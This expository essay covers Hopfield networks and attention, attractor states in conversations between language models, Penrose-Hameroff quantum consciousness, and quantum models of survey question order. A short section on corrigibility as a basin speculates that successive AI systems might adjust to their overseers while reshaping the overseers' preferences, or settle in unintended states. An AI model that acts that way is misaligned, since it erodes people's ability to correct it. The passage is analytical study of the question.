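The analogy is formal, and about as strong as an analogy can be. Hopfield called the symmetric network "isomorphic with an Ising model", a physics model of interacting spins that point up or down. A result about those spins therefore also applies to the network, even though neurons and atoms have little else in common. The physics also gave people a new number they could check.

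### One-way connections

The result may not apply to brains. Two spins share a single energy of interaction, so their coupling must be symmetric. Connections between neurons don't have to be. One neuron can send signals to another without receiving any back, and if signals pass both ways, the two connections can have different strengths. This disanalogy is critical because the proof that the energy always falls depends on symmetry.

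Hopfield knew this and tested networks without symmetry. He gave 30 neurons random connections that could differ in the two directions. Most runs still settled into one of a few stable states, some alternated between two states, and others wandered irregularly within a small region. He also stored patterns in the usual way and then deleted one of the two connections between each pair of neurons. The network made more errors but still had stable memories, and its signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of about √2.

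Hopfield explained that, without symmetry, each flip changes the energy by the usual negative amount plus a second amount that is as likely to be positive as negative. The second amount acts like heat, which jostles the spins of a magnet without necessarily destroying its order. So the conclusion can still hold without the proof, but the evidence for it comes from simulating networks, not from magnets. The simulations assumed random patterns and very simple neurons. Mézard thinks forty years of computational neuroscience have borne out Hopfield's bet that the details would not matter much.

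### From magnets to attention

Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, who had made the Boltzmann machine by adding random, heat-like behaviour to Hopfield's network. According to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), a simplified Boltzmann machine helped researchers train networks with many layers in the 2000s, until other methods replaced it.

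The other line of work that grew out of Hopfield's network concerns storage. To calculate the network's energy, you can multiply its state by each stored pattern, entry by entry, then add up the products for each pattern and square each total. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power, which makes the best match count for more. With a power of n, the number of patterns that a network of d neurons can hold grows as d^(n−1). In 2017 Mete Demircigil and others used an exponential function instead, which raised the limit to 2^(d/2), or about 10¹⁵ for 100 neurons. However, the basins shrink to almost nothing when the network is that full.

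Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this to states that can take any value, and found that the new update rule was one that engineers already used. It is

new state = X softmax(βXᵀξ),

where ξ is the current state, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and β sets how strongly the rule favours the best match. The rule scores each pattern against the current state, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patterns. The attention heads of a language model do the same.

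Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (0.8, 0.4). With β = 5, the scores are 4 and 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the new state is (0.88, 0.12). A second update gives (0.98, 0.02), so the network recalls the first pattern. In attention, β is normally 1/√d, which is about 0.71 here. The first update then gives (0.57, 0.43) and the second (0.52, 0.48), so the state moves towards the average of the two patterns and the network recalls neither.

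Ramsauer and colleagues found that averaging of this kind is common in trained models. Attention heads in the first layers mostly average over all the patterns, and those in higher layers mostly average over some of them. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) adds that the match with attention is exact only for a single head that uses the vectors as they are. In a real language model, each head first transforms the vectors with learned matrices and also transforms what it passes on, so there is no guarantee that an energy falls from one layer to the next.

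This memory also differs from the one Benzon compared to a hologram. In a language model, the patterns that attention searches come from the text the model is processing, not from what it learned in training. Engineers had built attention into language models by 2017 without using the physics of magnets. The physics came later and contributed a proof about storage and some new network components that did well on several benchmarks.

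### Attractors in conversation

For Hopfield's network, it is clear what the states are, what moves the system from one to another, and how often it ends up in each. The same three questions are worth asking about any claim that an AI system has an attractor.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on tests of its model Claude Opus 4. When two copies talked to each other with no task, they tended to discuss consciousness, then thank each other warmly, and finally exchange spiritual phrases and emoji or fall nearly silent. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. One of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In automated safety tests, some of which gave the model a harmful task, the state appeared within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

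The state of this system is the whole conversation so far, and the model's next reply changes it. Because the conversation only gets longer, it can never return to an earlier state as a magnet can. Only its topic and style can settle, and how strongly they do so depends on the setting. According to the online post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, about 100% of open-ended conversations reach bliss. But when the models could end a conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, and Nautilus reports that they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

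Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to what happens when an AI image generator repeatedly copies its own output, so that a slight bias grows with each round. If each reply made a trait 5% stronger, the trait would be more than four times as strong after 30 replies. This plausibly explains how the drift starts, but an attractor is a state that a system settles into, so the explanation would also need something that stops the growth.

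Later models drift toward other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations for each model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (about 50%). These figures are for topics, not endings, so they don't contradict the higher figure for bliss. They suggest that where a conversation goes depends on how developers trained the model.

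The most careful measurements come from Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted every reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then subtracted each topic's average and compared the final replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations started out much like other models' but ended in a region of their own. This also happened when the models had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds.

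One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. For each model they divided the average squared distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endings. Every model scored above 1, which they took as a sign of separate basins. But the score always equals

1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A,

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models' endings and D is the distance between their centres. It can't be less than 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. Half of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence, although a fixed limit of 20 turns can't show that a conversation had stopped moving.

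When different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards its partner's attractor, the place where the partner would have ended alone. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. But the models also moved away from the line between the two attractors, by about 0.8 on the same scale, so that line describes only part of their movement. It is also hard to tell whether Haiku pulls harder than other models or is just harder to move. If a spring joins two balls and one is more firmly anchored, that ball moves less, even though the spring pulls equally on both.

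### Corrigibility as a basin

Christiano's claim that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction concerns a slower process. The states are the goals of successive AI systems, and they change through the choices that people and AI systems make when they build the next one. Hopfield measured his basins by changing a known number of neurons and watching whether the network changed them back, but Christiano offered no measurement. A similar test for corrigibility would give a model a known fault, let it help train its successor, and check whether the fault shrank over several rounds. Even a good result would not answer Gillen's objection, because the experimenters would know which fault to look for.

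Hopfield's network also shows that local corrections don't always converge. In the pair of neurons with unequal connections, each neuron keeps adjusting to the other and neither settles. Something similar could happen if AI systems adjust to their overseers' preferences while also changing those preferences. Some of the stable states in Hopfield's simulations were ones he had never stored, so a line of AI systems might also settle in a state that nobody intended.

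*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports measurements of language models trained over ten generations on text that earlier models had produced. The changes from one generation to the next shrank roughly as e^(−0.18n), where n is the number of generations, much as a ball slows near the bottom of a valley. Five runs with different random seeds also converged on language with less varied constructions. In the study's interpretation, this language reflects the model's built-in bias about what language is like.

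## Quantum collapse in the brain's microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff think that consciousness arises when quantum states collapse inside microtubules, the protein tubes that give cells their structure. They mean this literally, whereas Hopfield compared a network of neurons to a magnet without supposing that neurons are magnetic. Their theory therefore needs physical evidence from brains, not just matching equations, though some steps in the argument still depend on analogies. The theory is relevant to AI because Penrose concludes that no computer can have human understanding.

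### Superposition, decoherence and collapse

An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above or below three hydrogen atoms. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, use it to explain the basic ideas. Quantum mechanics allows the molecule to be in the state

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩,

which is called a superposition. The amplitudes a and b are complex numbers, with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Anyone who measures the nitrogen's position will find it up with probability |a|² and down with probability |b|².

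If a and b are both 1/√2, each result has a probability of ½, but the molecule is not like a coin that has landed without anyone looking at it. The difference shows up in another measurement, which distinguishes the state "plus", (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2, from the state "minus", (|up⟩ − |down⟩)/√2. A molecule in the superposition gives plus every time, because its two parts add up for plus and cancel for minus. A molecule that is simply up, or simply down, gives plus only half the time.

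This interference is easy to lose. An air molecule that bounces off the ammonia will move off slightly differently depending on where the nitrogen is. The ammonia and the air become entangled, meaning that neither has a complete quantum state of its own. Let c be the overlap between the two possible states of the air, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. In the simplest case, the probability of plus is then

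(1 + c)/2.

If each of 1,000 air molecules contributes an overlap of 0.99, c is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the interference almost disappears. Physicists call this decoherence. Tomaz and colleagues estimate that decoherence takes about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for ammonia gas at room temperature and pressure. The superposition still exists, but it has spread into the surroundings, where nobody can observe its effects.

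Decoherence leaves all the possible outcomes in the equations, but a measurement shows only one. Collapse is the change from several possible outcomes to one. The Schrödinger equation, which describes the system until then, is deterministic and doesn't produce collapse. Physicists disagree about whether collapse happens at all. In the many-worlds interpretation it doesn't, because each outcome occurs in its own branch of the universe. In objective collapse theories, including Penrose's, it is a physical process that needs no observer.

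### From Gödel to insight

Penrose's argument begins with Kurt Gödel's proof that no sound formal system of arithmetic can derive every truth of arithmetic. A formal system consists of a list of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is sound if all its theorems are true. As Wrigley's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* explains, for a suitable system S there is a sentence G which in effect says that S cannot derive G. If S derived G, then G would be false and S would not be sound. So if S is sound, it cannot derive G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't let the system derive every truth, because the larger system has a similar sentence of its own.

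A computer that produces theorems by fixed rules is a formal system of this kind. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the computer's Gödel sentence is true, although it cannot derive that sentence. If that holds for every such computer, mathematicians' understanding is not a computation. Wrigley considers this the most persuasive argument of its kind but thinks it fails.

One weakness is that we must already know that S is sound to see that G is true. The usual axioms of arithmetic are easy to accept as sound. But a program that reproduced all of a mathematician's reasoning would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether everything it would prove is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is sound, and a suitable S can also prove a version of this conditional, with "consistent" in place of "sound".

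The human advantage would therefore have to be an ability to recognise which systems are sound. People can do this to some extent, but not reliably. For example, Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had tried to build arithmetic. If mathematicians judge soundness fallibly, a computer might do the same, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule that out.

### From insight to gravity

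If human insight is non-computable, it has to come from a physical process that no computer can simulate. Penrose looks for such a process in quantum collapse, where he thinks present-day physics is incomplete.

Ordinary quantum processes would not be enough for Penrose's argument, because a quantum computer in the brain could compute only what a conventional computer can, given enough time and memory. Randomness would not be enough either. No program can predict a series of fair coin tosses, but tossing coins doesn't help anyone see that a theorem is true. Penrose needs a law of collapse whose results are non-computable in a way that helps people to reason, and he has not proposed one. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues point out in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) that he has no equation for how a collapse unfolds.

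He does have a formula for how long a superposition lasts. In general relativity, mass bends spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places would put spacetime in a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that the passage of time is not well defined for such a combination, which makes it unstable. It should last about

τ = ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same time independently. In his convention,

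E = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′,

where G here is the gravitational constant and δρ(r) is the difference between the two mass densities at the point r. A larger mass gives a larger E and a quicker collapse. Tomaz and colleagues report collapse times of billions of years for an isolated molecule and 10⁻²⁷ seconds for a body of 10 kilograms.

Penrose argues for this formula partly by analogy. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a state whose energy is uncertain by ΔE changes noticeably in a time of about ħ/ΔE. Penrose treats the gravitational self-energy as an uncertainty of this kind. Tomaz and colleagues report Shan Gao's objection that this reasoning is not rigorous enough. Bartha's test helps to show why. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the link between energy and time follows from the Schrödinger equation. Collapse departs from that equation, so the link may not hold for collapse,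 which is where Penrose needs it. The formula could still be right. Diósi derived it independently, which lends it some support, but Tomaz and colleagues think the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Looking for signs of collapse

Unlike Penrose, Diósi has an equation for the collapse, and experimenters can test one of its predictions. In his model, a random disturbance acts on all matter at all times. It collapses large superpositions, but it also jostles particles that are already in one place, and charged particles radiate when jostled. In 2021, a team at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported using a germanium detector to search for this radiation.

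The amount of radiation depends on a length R₀, over which the theory smears out the mass of each particle. Some smearing is necessary because a mass concentrated at a point would make E infinite and collapse instantaneous. Penrose suggested setting R₀ to the distance over which atomic nuclei are naturally spread out, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the cold germanium. This choice leaves the theory with no adjustable numbers.

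For this detector, the expected number of events was 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ divided by R₀³, or about 144,000 for Penrose's value of R₀. In about 62 days the detector recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, while the team expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. R₀ therefore had to be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value. Two later experiments raised this lower limit.

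| Experiment | Material | R₀ must be larger than (95% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso (2021) | Germanium | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Majorana (2022, corrected 2023) | Germanium | about 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| XENONnT (2026) | Liquid xenon | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

(The Majorana team's own figure was 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, but it used a convention in which the predicted radiation is 8π times stronger.)

Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and members of the Gran Sasso team, explain that the experiments ruled out only the combination of Diósi's dynamics with Penrose's length. The common summary, that they ruled out the Diósi–Penrose theory, therefore goes too far. Diósi's dynamics survives with an R₀ above the latest limit, and so might a version in which the disturbance is weaker at high frequencies and produces less radiation.

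Penrose's collapse time, they write, "was not tested at all". His idea predicts no radiation, since he has no equation in which particles would jostle. A direct test would put something like a tiny mirror into a superposition and measure how long the interference lasts, but experimenters cannot yet isolate a mirror well enough. So the main reason Penrose's idea hasn't been ruled out is that it predicts less than Diósi's, which isn't evidence that it is true.

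### From gravity to microtubules

Hameroff proposed that the collapses happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes built from a protein called tubulin. Microtubules help cells keep their shape, move and divide. In early versions of the theory, each tubulin molecule was in a superposition of two shapes. In *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) explain that later versions rely on superpositions of electrical states, involving electrons shared around rings of atoms in the protein. Hameroff and Penrose call the theory orchestrated objective reduction because they think the microtubules orchestrate the collapses.

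The brain is warm and wet, so decoherence is an obvious problem. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would lose its coherence in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski made different assumptions about the electrical properties of the surroundings and the microtubule's shielding, and got between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, at least a hundred million times longer. Gassab and colleagues consider this long enough to matter for the brain, although a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, ten times the higher figure.

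In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) defends the recalculation. He says that Tegmark placed the two positions of a tubulin molecule unrealistically far apart. Tegmark also assumed thermal equilibrium, but living cells use a steady supply of energy to stay out of equilibrium. Both objections to Tegmark's figure are reasonable, but they don't establish the recalculation's longer figure, which also comes from a model rather than a measurement.

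The theory needs more than a long coherence time, because gravity has to cause the collapse before decoherence sets in. As a rough estimate, a carbon nucleus with a mass m of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms has a self-energy of about Gm²/R₀ when it is in two places further apart than R₀. With Penrose's value of R₀ for germanium, this is 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ joules, and the collapse would take about 600 million years. If many nuclei each shift by less than the distance between them, their energies roughly add up. A collapse within 10⁻⁴ seconds then needs about 2 × 10²⁰ nuclei, or 4 milligrams of carbon, in a single superposition. A collapse within 10⁻¹³ seconds needs 4 tonnes. If each nucleus's mass is concentrated within the nucleus itself, the amounts fall to about 2 micrograms and 2 kilograms, but the second is still more than a human brain weighs.

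If Tegmark's estimate is about right, the superposition would lose coherence before gravity could collapse it. With the longer estimate, gravity might collapse it first, but a superposition of that much matter would normally lose coherence sooner than one in a single microtubule.

Moving the two positions closer together stops helping once their separation is smaller than R₀. In the formula that Tomaz and colleagues use for ammonia, halving the separation makes coherence last four times as long. But below R₀, halving it also divides the gravitational self-energy by four, so the collapse takes four times as long too. Relying on electrons has a similar drawback. They are so light that their own gravitational self-energy is negligible, so the collapse would be even slower unless heavier nuclei moved with them.

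In 2024 Babcock and colleagues found a quantum effect called superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. Microtubules contain a lot of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. In superradiance, many tryptophans share the absorbed energy and emit light together. Tomaz and colleagues find the result astonishing, because fluorescence takes nanoseconds and it is hard to see how coherence could last that long. Gassab and colleagues suggest that the effect may protect cells from ultraviolet damage. The result makes it more plausible that microtubules can sustain some quantum states, but the experiment didn't involve gravity or a working brain.

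### Rats under anaesthetic

The best-known experimental support for the theory comes from Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College. Wiest and a group of students gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules in the brain, then had them breathe isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took significantly longer to lose consciousness. The average delay was 1.9 times the typical variation between rats (Cohen's d = 1.9). If the times followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a treated rat would stay awake longer than an untreated one about 91% of the time.

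The result suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. Other evidence also suggests this. In one study, surgical patients who had taken chemotherapy drugs that bind to microtubules were slightly resistant to anaesthetics. Wiest accepts that isoflurane also has other targets.

None of this shows that anything quantum is involved. Schmeidel's *Wellesley team's new research on anesthesia unlocks important clues* quotes Wiest's reason for inferring a quantum mechanism: "we don't know of another (i.e,. classical) way" for anaesthetics on microtubules to cause unconsciousness. But any theory in which isoflurane acts through microtubules predicts the delay, whether or not the mechanism is quantum. Neurons use microtubules as tracks to carry proteins and chemical transmitters to their synapses, so disturbing the tracks could weaken the signals between neurons. Wiest answers that isoflurane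 does weaken these signals, but apparently by mechanisms that don't involve microtubules. That makes one classical explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out others that nobody has thought of yet.

A better test would change a quantum property and leave the chemistry almost unchanged. Xenon is an anaesthetic, and some of its isotopes differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property that has little effect on chemical reactions. A few experiments have found hints that isotopes of xenon or lithium differ in their effects on the brain. In a review that The Debrief (2026) describes, Xun Ma and Aoping Wang consider this evidence sparse and heavily disputed. Even a clear result might favour a rival theory that places the quantum states in phosphorus nuclei, not microtubules.

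### From collapse to consciousness

Even if gravity does collapse quantum states in microtubules, it is unclear why this should produce an experience. Critics often complain that quantum theories of consciousness link quantum mechanics to consciousness because both are mysterious. Ma and Wang make a similar criticism when they write that people often use quantum terms in "a largely narrative or analogical manner". They add that Penrose and Hameroff's theory has no rule for getting from a quantum state to what an experience is like.

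The charge is a little unfair to Penrose, who connects consciousness to quantum physics because of the Gödel argument. But without that argument, most of what remains is resemblance. Wiest relies on a resemblance between two kinds of unity. Conscious experience is unified in that we see a moving red ball, not a separate colour, shape and motion. Entangled particles are unified in that they share one quantum state. Wiest proposes that the unity of experience is the unity of an entangled state.

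Entanglement is too common to explain the unity of conscious experience by itself. Decoherence spreads entanglement, so an ammonia molecule and the air around it are unified in this sense, yet they presumably have no experiences. An advocate would have to say which entangled states are conscious and why. Orchestration is meant to do this, but until someone defines it precisely, the argument relies on the word "unity" to link entanglement and conscious experience, which may have little in common.

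Wiest also draws an analogy with the path integral, a method that calculates a system's behaviour by adding up contributions from every path it could take. Wiest writes that it is as if nature considered all these paths and chose the best, and conjectures that brains could use this to make decisions. But the same mathematics applies to a thrown ball, which doesn't make decisions.

Wiest also argues that a quantum memory could hold exponentially more than a classical one. But he compares it with Hopfield's original network. The later networks of Demircigil and others are also classical, and they already have exponential capacity. Wiest also cites evidence that people's judgments follow the rules of quantum probability, but those rules can describe judgments without any quantum physics in the brain.

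### What follows for computers

This theory leads to two different conclusions, that computers cannot match human mathematical insight and that they cannot be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate them by classifying objections to digital consciousness, first by what a computer is supposed to lack.

| Level | What a computer would lack | Example |
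|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ability to produce the right outputs from its inputs | Gödel's theorem shows that insight is non-computable |
| 2 | The right method for getting from inputs to outputs | Consciousness needs analogue processing |
| 3 | The right physical structure | Consciousness needs quantum processes |

It then sorts the objections by strength. Degree 1 is the claim that consciousness depends on something besides computation, which a digital machine might still have. Degree 2 is the claim that a digital machine would have great practical difficulty meeting the requirements, and degree 3 is the claim that it could not possibly meet them.

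Campero and colleagues put the Gödel objection at level 1 and degree 3. They put the quantum objection at level 3. It has degree 1 if consciousness needs quantum computation and a quantum computer counts as a digital machine, and probably degree 3 otherwise. So even if Hameroff were right about microtubules, a machine might still be conscious, since engineers might build one with the necessary quantum states.

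An objection at level 1 concerns what a machine can do, so mathematical results are relevant to it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted an AI model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture says that a certain kind of map between spaces can always be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is constant and not zero. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. In an interview at the time for *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI could not yet produce a long and delicate proof, because models tended to cover gaps with plausible filler.

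That changed within four months, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed, on November 20. He found the proof by working with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and dozens of people compiled it successfully.

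Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof doesn't show what the model could have done alone. Other results involved much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

None of these results strictly refutes Penrose, because a theorem proved in Lean is one a formal system can derive, and Gödel's argument concerns truths that a given system cannot derive. But the results count heavily against the looser claim that original mathematics takes an insight computers cannot have. That claim accounts for much of the appeal of Penrose's argument. Mathematicians spend most of their time proving things that follow from accepted axioms, and computers can now do this on some of the hardest problems.

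Penrose's defenders could reply that the models don't understand their proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not. Many mathematicians are also disappointed. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, said that one could check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". These are good reasons to want better proofs, but whether people understand a proof is a separate question from whether the system that found it does.

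Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, makes that second question easier to investigate by treating understanding as a set of abilities, which a person, a community or a neural network might have. One of his examples is the fact that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². Multiplying out the general formula proves it:

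(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

This proof is correct but doesn't explain why the fact is true. A better proof uses the numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Each such number has a norm of a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the result follows. Someone who understands this can use the same idea on other problems. On Avigad's account, people could test a model for abilities like these without first settling whether it is conscious. The model might well have some of these abilities and lack others. In July, Buzzard still thought machines were very bad at asking interesting questions.

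The conclusion about consciousness is harder to test, because a level 3 objection allows a machine to produce all the right outputs and still lack experience. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, likewise implies that a system with no feedback could reproduce any input–output behaviour without being conscious. On views like these, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence for or against Claude being conscious.

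Penrose connects the two conclusions by holding that real mathematical understanding requires consciousness. A defender who accepts this can say that Claude found the proof without understanding it. But then original mathematics does not require a non-computable process, so people's ability to do it is no reason to think that their brains contain one. The case for such a process would have to rest on the claim that people can recognise that a formal system is sound, which is the weakest part of the Gödel argument.

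## Quantum probability without quantum physics

Quantum cognition is a research programme that uses the probability rules of quantum theory to describe human judgment. Its best-known advocates include the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Emmanuel Pothos and the physicist Diederik Aerts. Unlike Penrose and Hameroff, they don't claim that anything quantum happens in the brain. Zheng Wang, who works with Busemeyer, told Inside Science that her team does not think the brain is a quantum computer. The analogy is purely formal, so its success depends on whether people's answers fit the equations.

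The standard example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans from September 1997. Interviewers asked half of them whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then the same about Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order. The share answering yes for Clinton was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while for Gore it was 68% first and 60% second. Ordinary probability theory can describe this by treating the two orders as different situations, but it doesn't determine how the results for the two orders should be related.

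### Two questions in a plane

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1. Each question is a pair of axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The probability of an answer is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrow and the axis for that answer. Giving the answer turns the arrow onto that axis, which is the counterpart of collapse in physics. The next question may have different axes, and the probabilities of its answers depend on the arrow's new direction.

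Suppose the yes axis for Clinton is at 0°, the yes axis for Gore is at 30°, and the arrow starts at 45°. The probability of a yes to the first question asked is cos²45°, or 50%, if it is about Clinton, and cos²15°, or 93.3%, if it is about Gore.

If Clinton comes first, half the people say yes to him. Their arrow is now 30° from Gore's yes axis, so 75% of them say yes to Gore. The other half say no to Clinton, so their arrow is 60° from Gore's yes axis and 25% of them say yes to Gore. In total, 50% say yes to Gore instead of 93.3%. The same method gives the figures for the opposite order.

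| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| No to both | 37.5% | 5.0% |

Clinton rises to 71.7% when he comes second, so both men move in the same direction as in the poll, though much further.

A plane is too simple to model the real poll. The angle between the two yes axes is the same in both directions, so the probability of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton should equal the probability of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore. Among people who gave a definite answer, the figures were 92% and 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) sets out strict equations that data must satisfy if each answer has only one axis. Wang and Busemeyer also allow an answer to occupy a plane or a larger space, so their model doesn't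 require the data to satisfy those equations. But such a flexible model can fit many results, so testing it requires a prediction that holds in any number of dimensions.

### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer found that the chance of a person answering the two questions differently should be the same whichever question comes first. In the table, it is 12.5% + 12.5% = 25% with Clinton first and 1.7% + 23.3% = 25% with Gore first.

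The general proof is short. Let P be the operation that projects the arrow onto the yes space for question A, and Q the same for question B. The operations for no are 1 − P and 1 − Q. Projecting twice onto the same space has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P. The probability of a pair of answers is the squared length of what is left of the arrow after both projections. When A comes first, this is the average of PQP for two yeses and of (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) for two noes, where the average is the one that quantum theory assigns to an operation in a given state. Adding them gives

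PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two answers are equally likely to match whichever question comes first. Wang and Busemeyer call this the quantum question (QQ) equality. It contains no angles or other numbers that a researcher could adjust to fit the data.

In the Clinton–Gore poll, 22.1% of people answered the two questions differently in one order and 22.5% in the other. The equality failed badly in a 1999 poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. There the figures were 34.2% and 19.0%. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers described each player's offence before asking about him, whereas the proof assumes that only the first answer changes a person's beliefs. The explanation is fair, but they gave it after the result was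 public.

In a much larger test, *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), the researchers checked the exact equality they had derived from the mathematics of quantum theory. They used 70 past national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. Inside Science reported that the equality held whenever the two questions came one after the other. It failed, as the team had predicted, in a survey with a third question in between. Seventy surveys provide a strong test, whereas one would be weak because, with 500 people in each order, chance alone can produce a gap of about five percentage points.

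### Classical models that obey the equality

Wang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that human judgments have a quantum nature and challenged others to find a classical explanation. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds with models in which people sometimes repeat their first answer.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a very simple model of this kind obeys the equality exactly. Let a and b be the shares of people who say yes to questions A and B when each comes first. With probability r, a person gives the second question the same answer as the first, and otherwise answers it as if it had come first. The chance of two different answers is then

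(1 − r)[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

which stays the same if a and b change places. The model still produces an order effect, because coming second changes the share who say yes to B by r(a − b).

This model fits the polls poorly. It changes the share for A by r(b − a), so one share must rise by exactly as much as the other falls. In a 1996 poll about hostility between black and white Americans, both shares rose when their question came second, by 12 and 10 percentage points. Kang also cites Wang and colleagues' finding that the size of the order effects barely correlates (0.04) with the difference between the two shares, though repetition would make them proportional. But a classical model can obey the equality, so the equality alone is not evidence that judgment follows quantum rules.

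The quantum model has its own problem with repeated questions. People asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again will usually repeat their first answer. In the example above, the model predicts that a person who said yes to both men would repeat the yes to Clinton only 75% of the time. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* shows that the standard model cannot combine order effects with stable answers. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, solve the problem with a more general type of quantum measurement. But Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, found that general measurements can violate the QQ equality. The broader theory permits the equality but no longer predicts it, and that prediction was the main evidence for the quantum approach.

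### Bell inequalities

Aerts and others make a different claim, that human judgments violate a Bell inequality. The physicist John Bell derived the first of these in 1964, and four other physicists found the version that most researchers now use. An experimenter asks a question on each of two sides and scores every answer as +1 or −1. There are two possible questions on each side. Call the answers a and a′ on one side and b and b′ on the other, and suppose that all four exist in advance, whichever questions the experimenter chooses. Then

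ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

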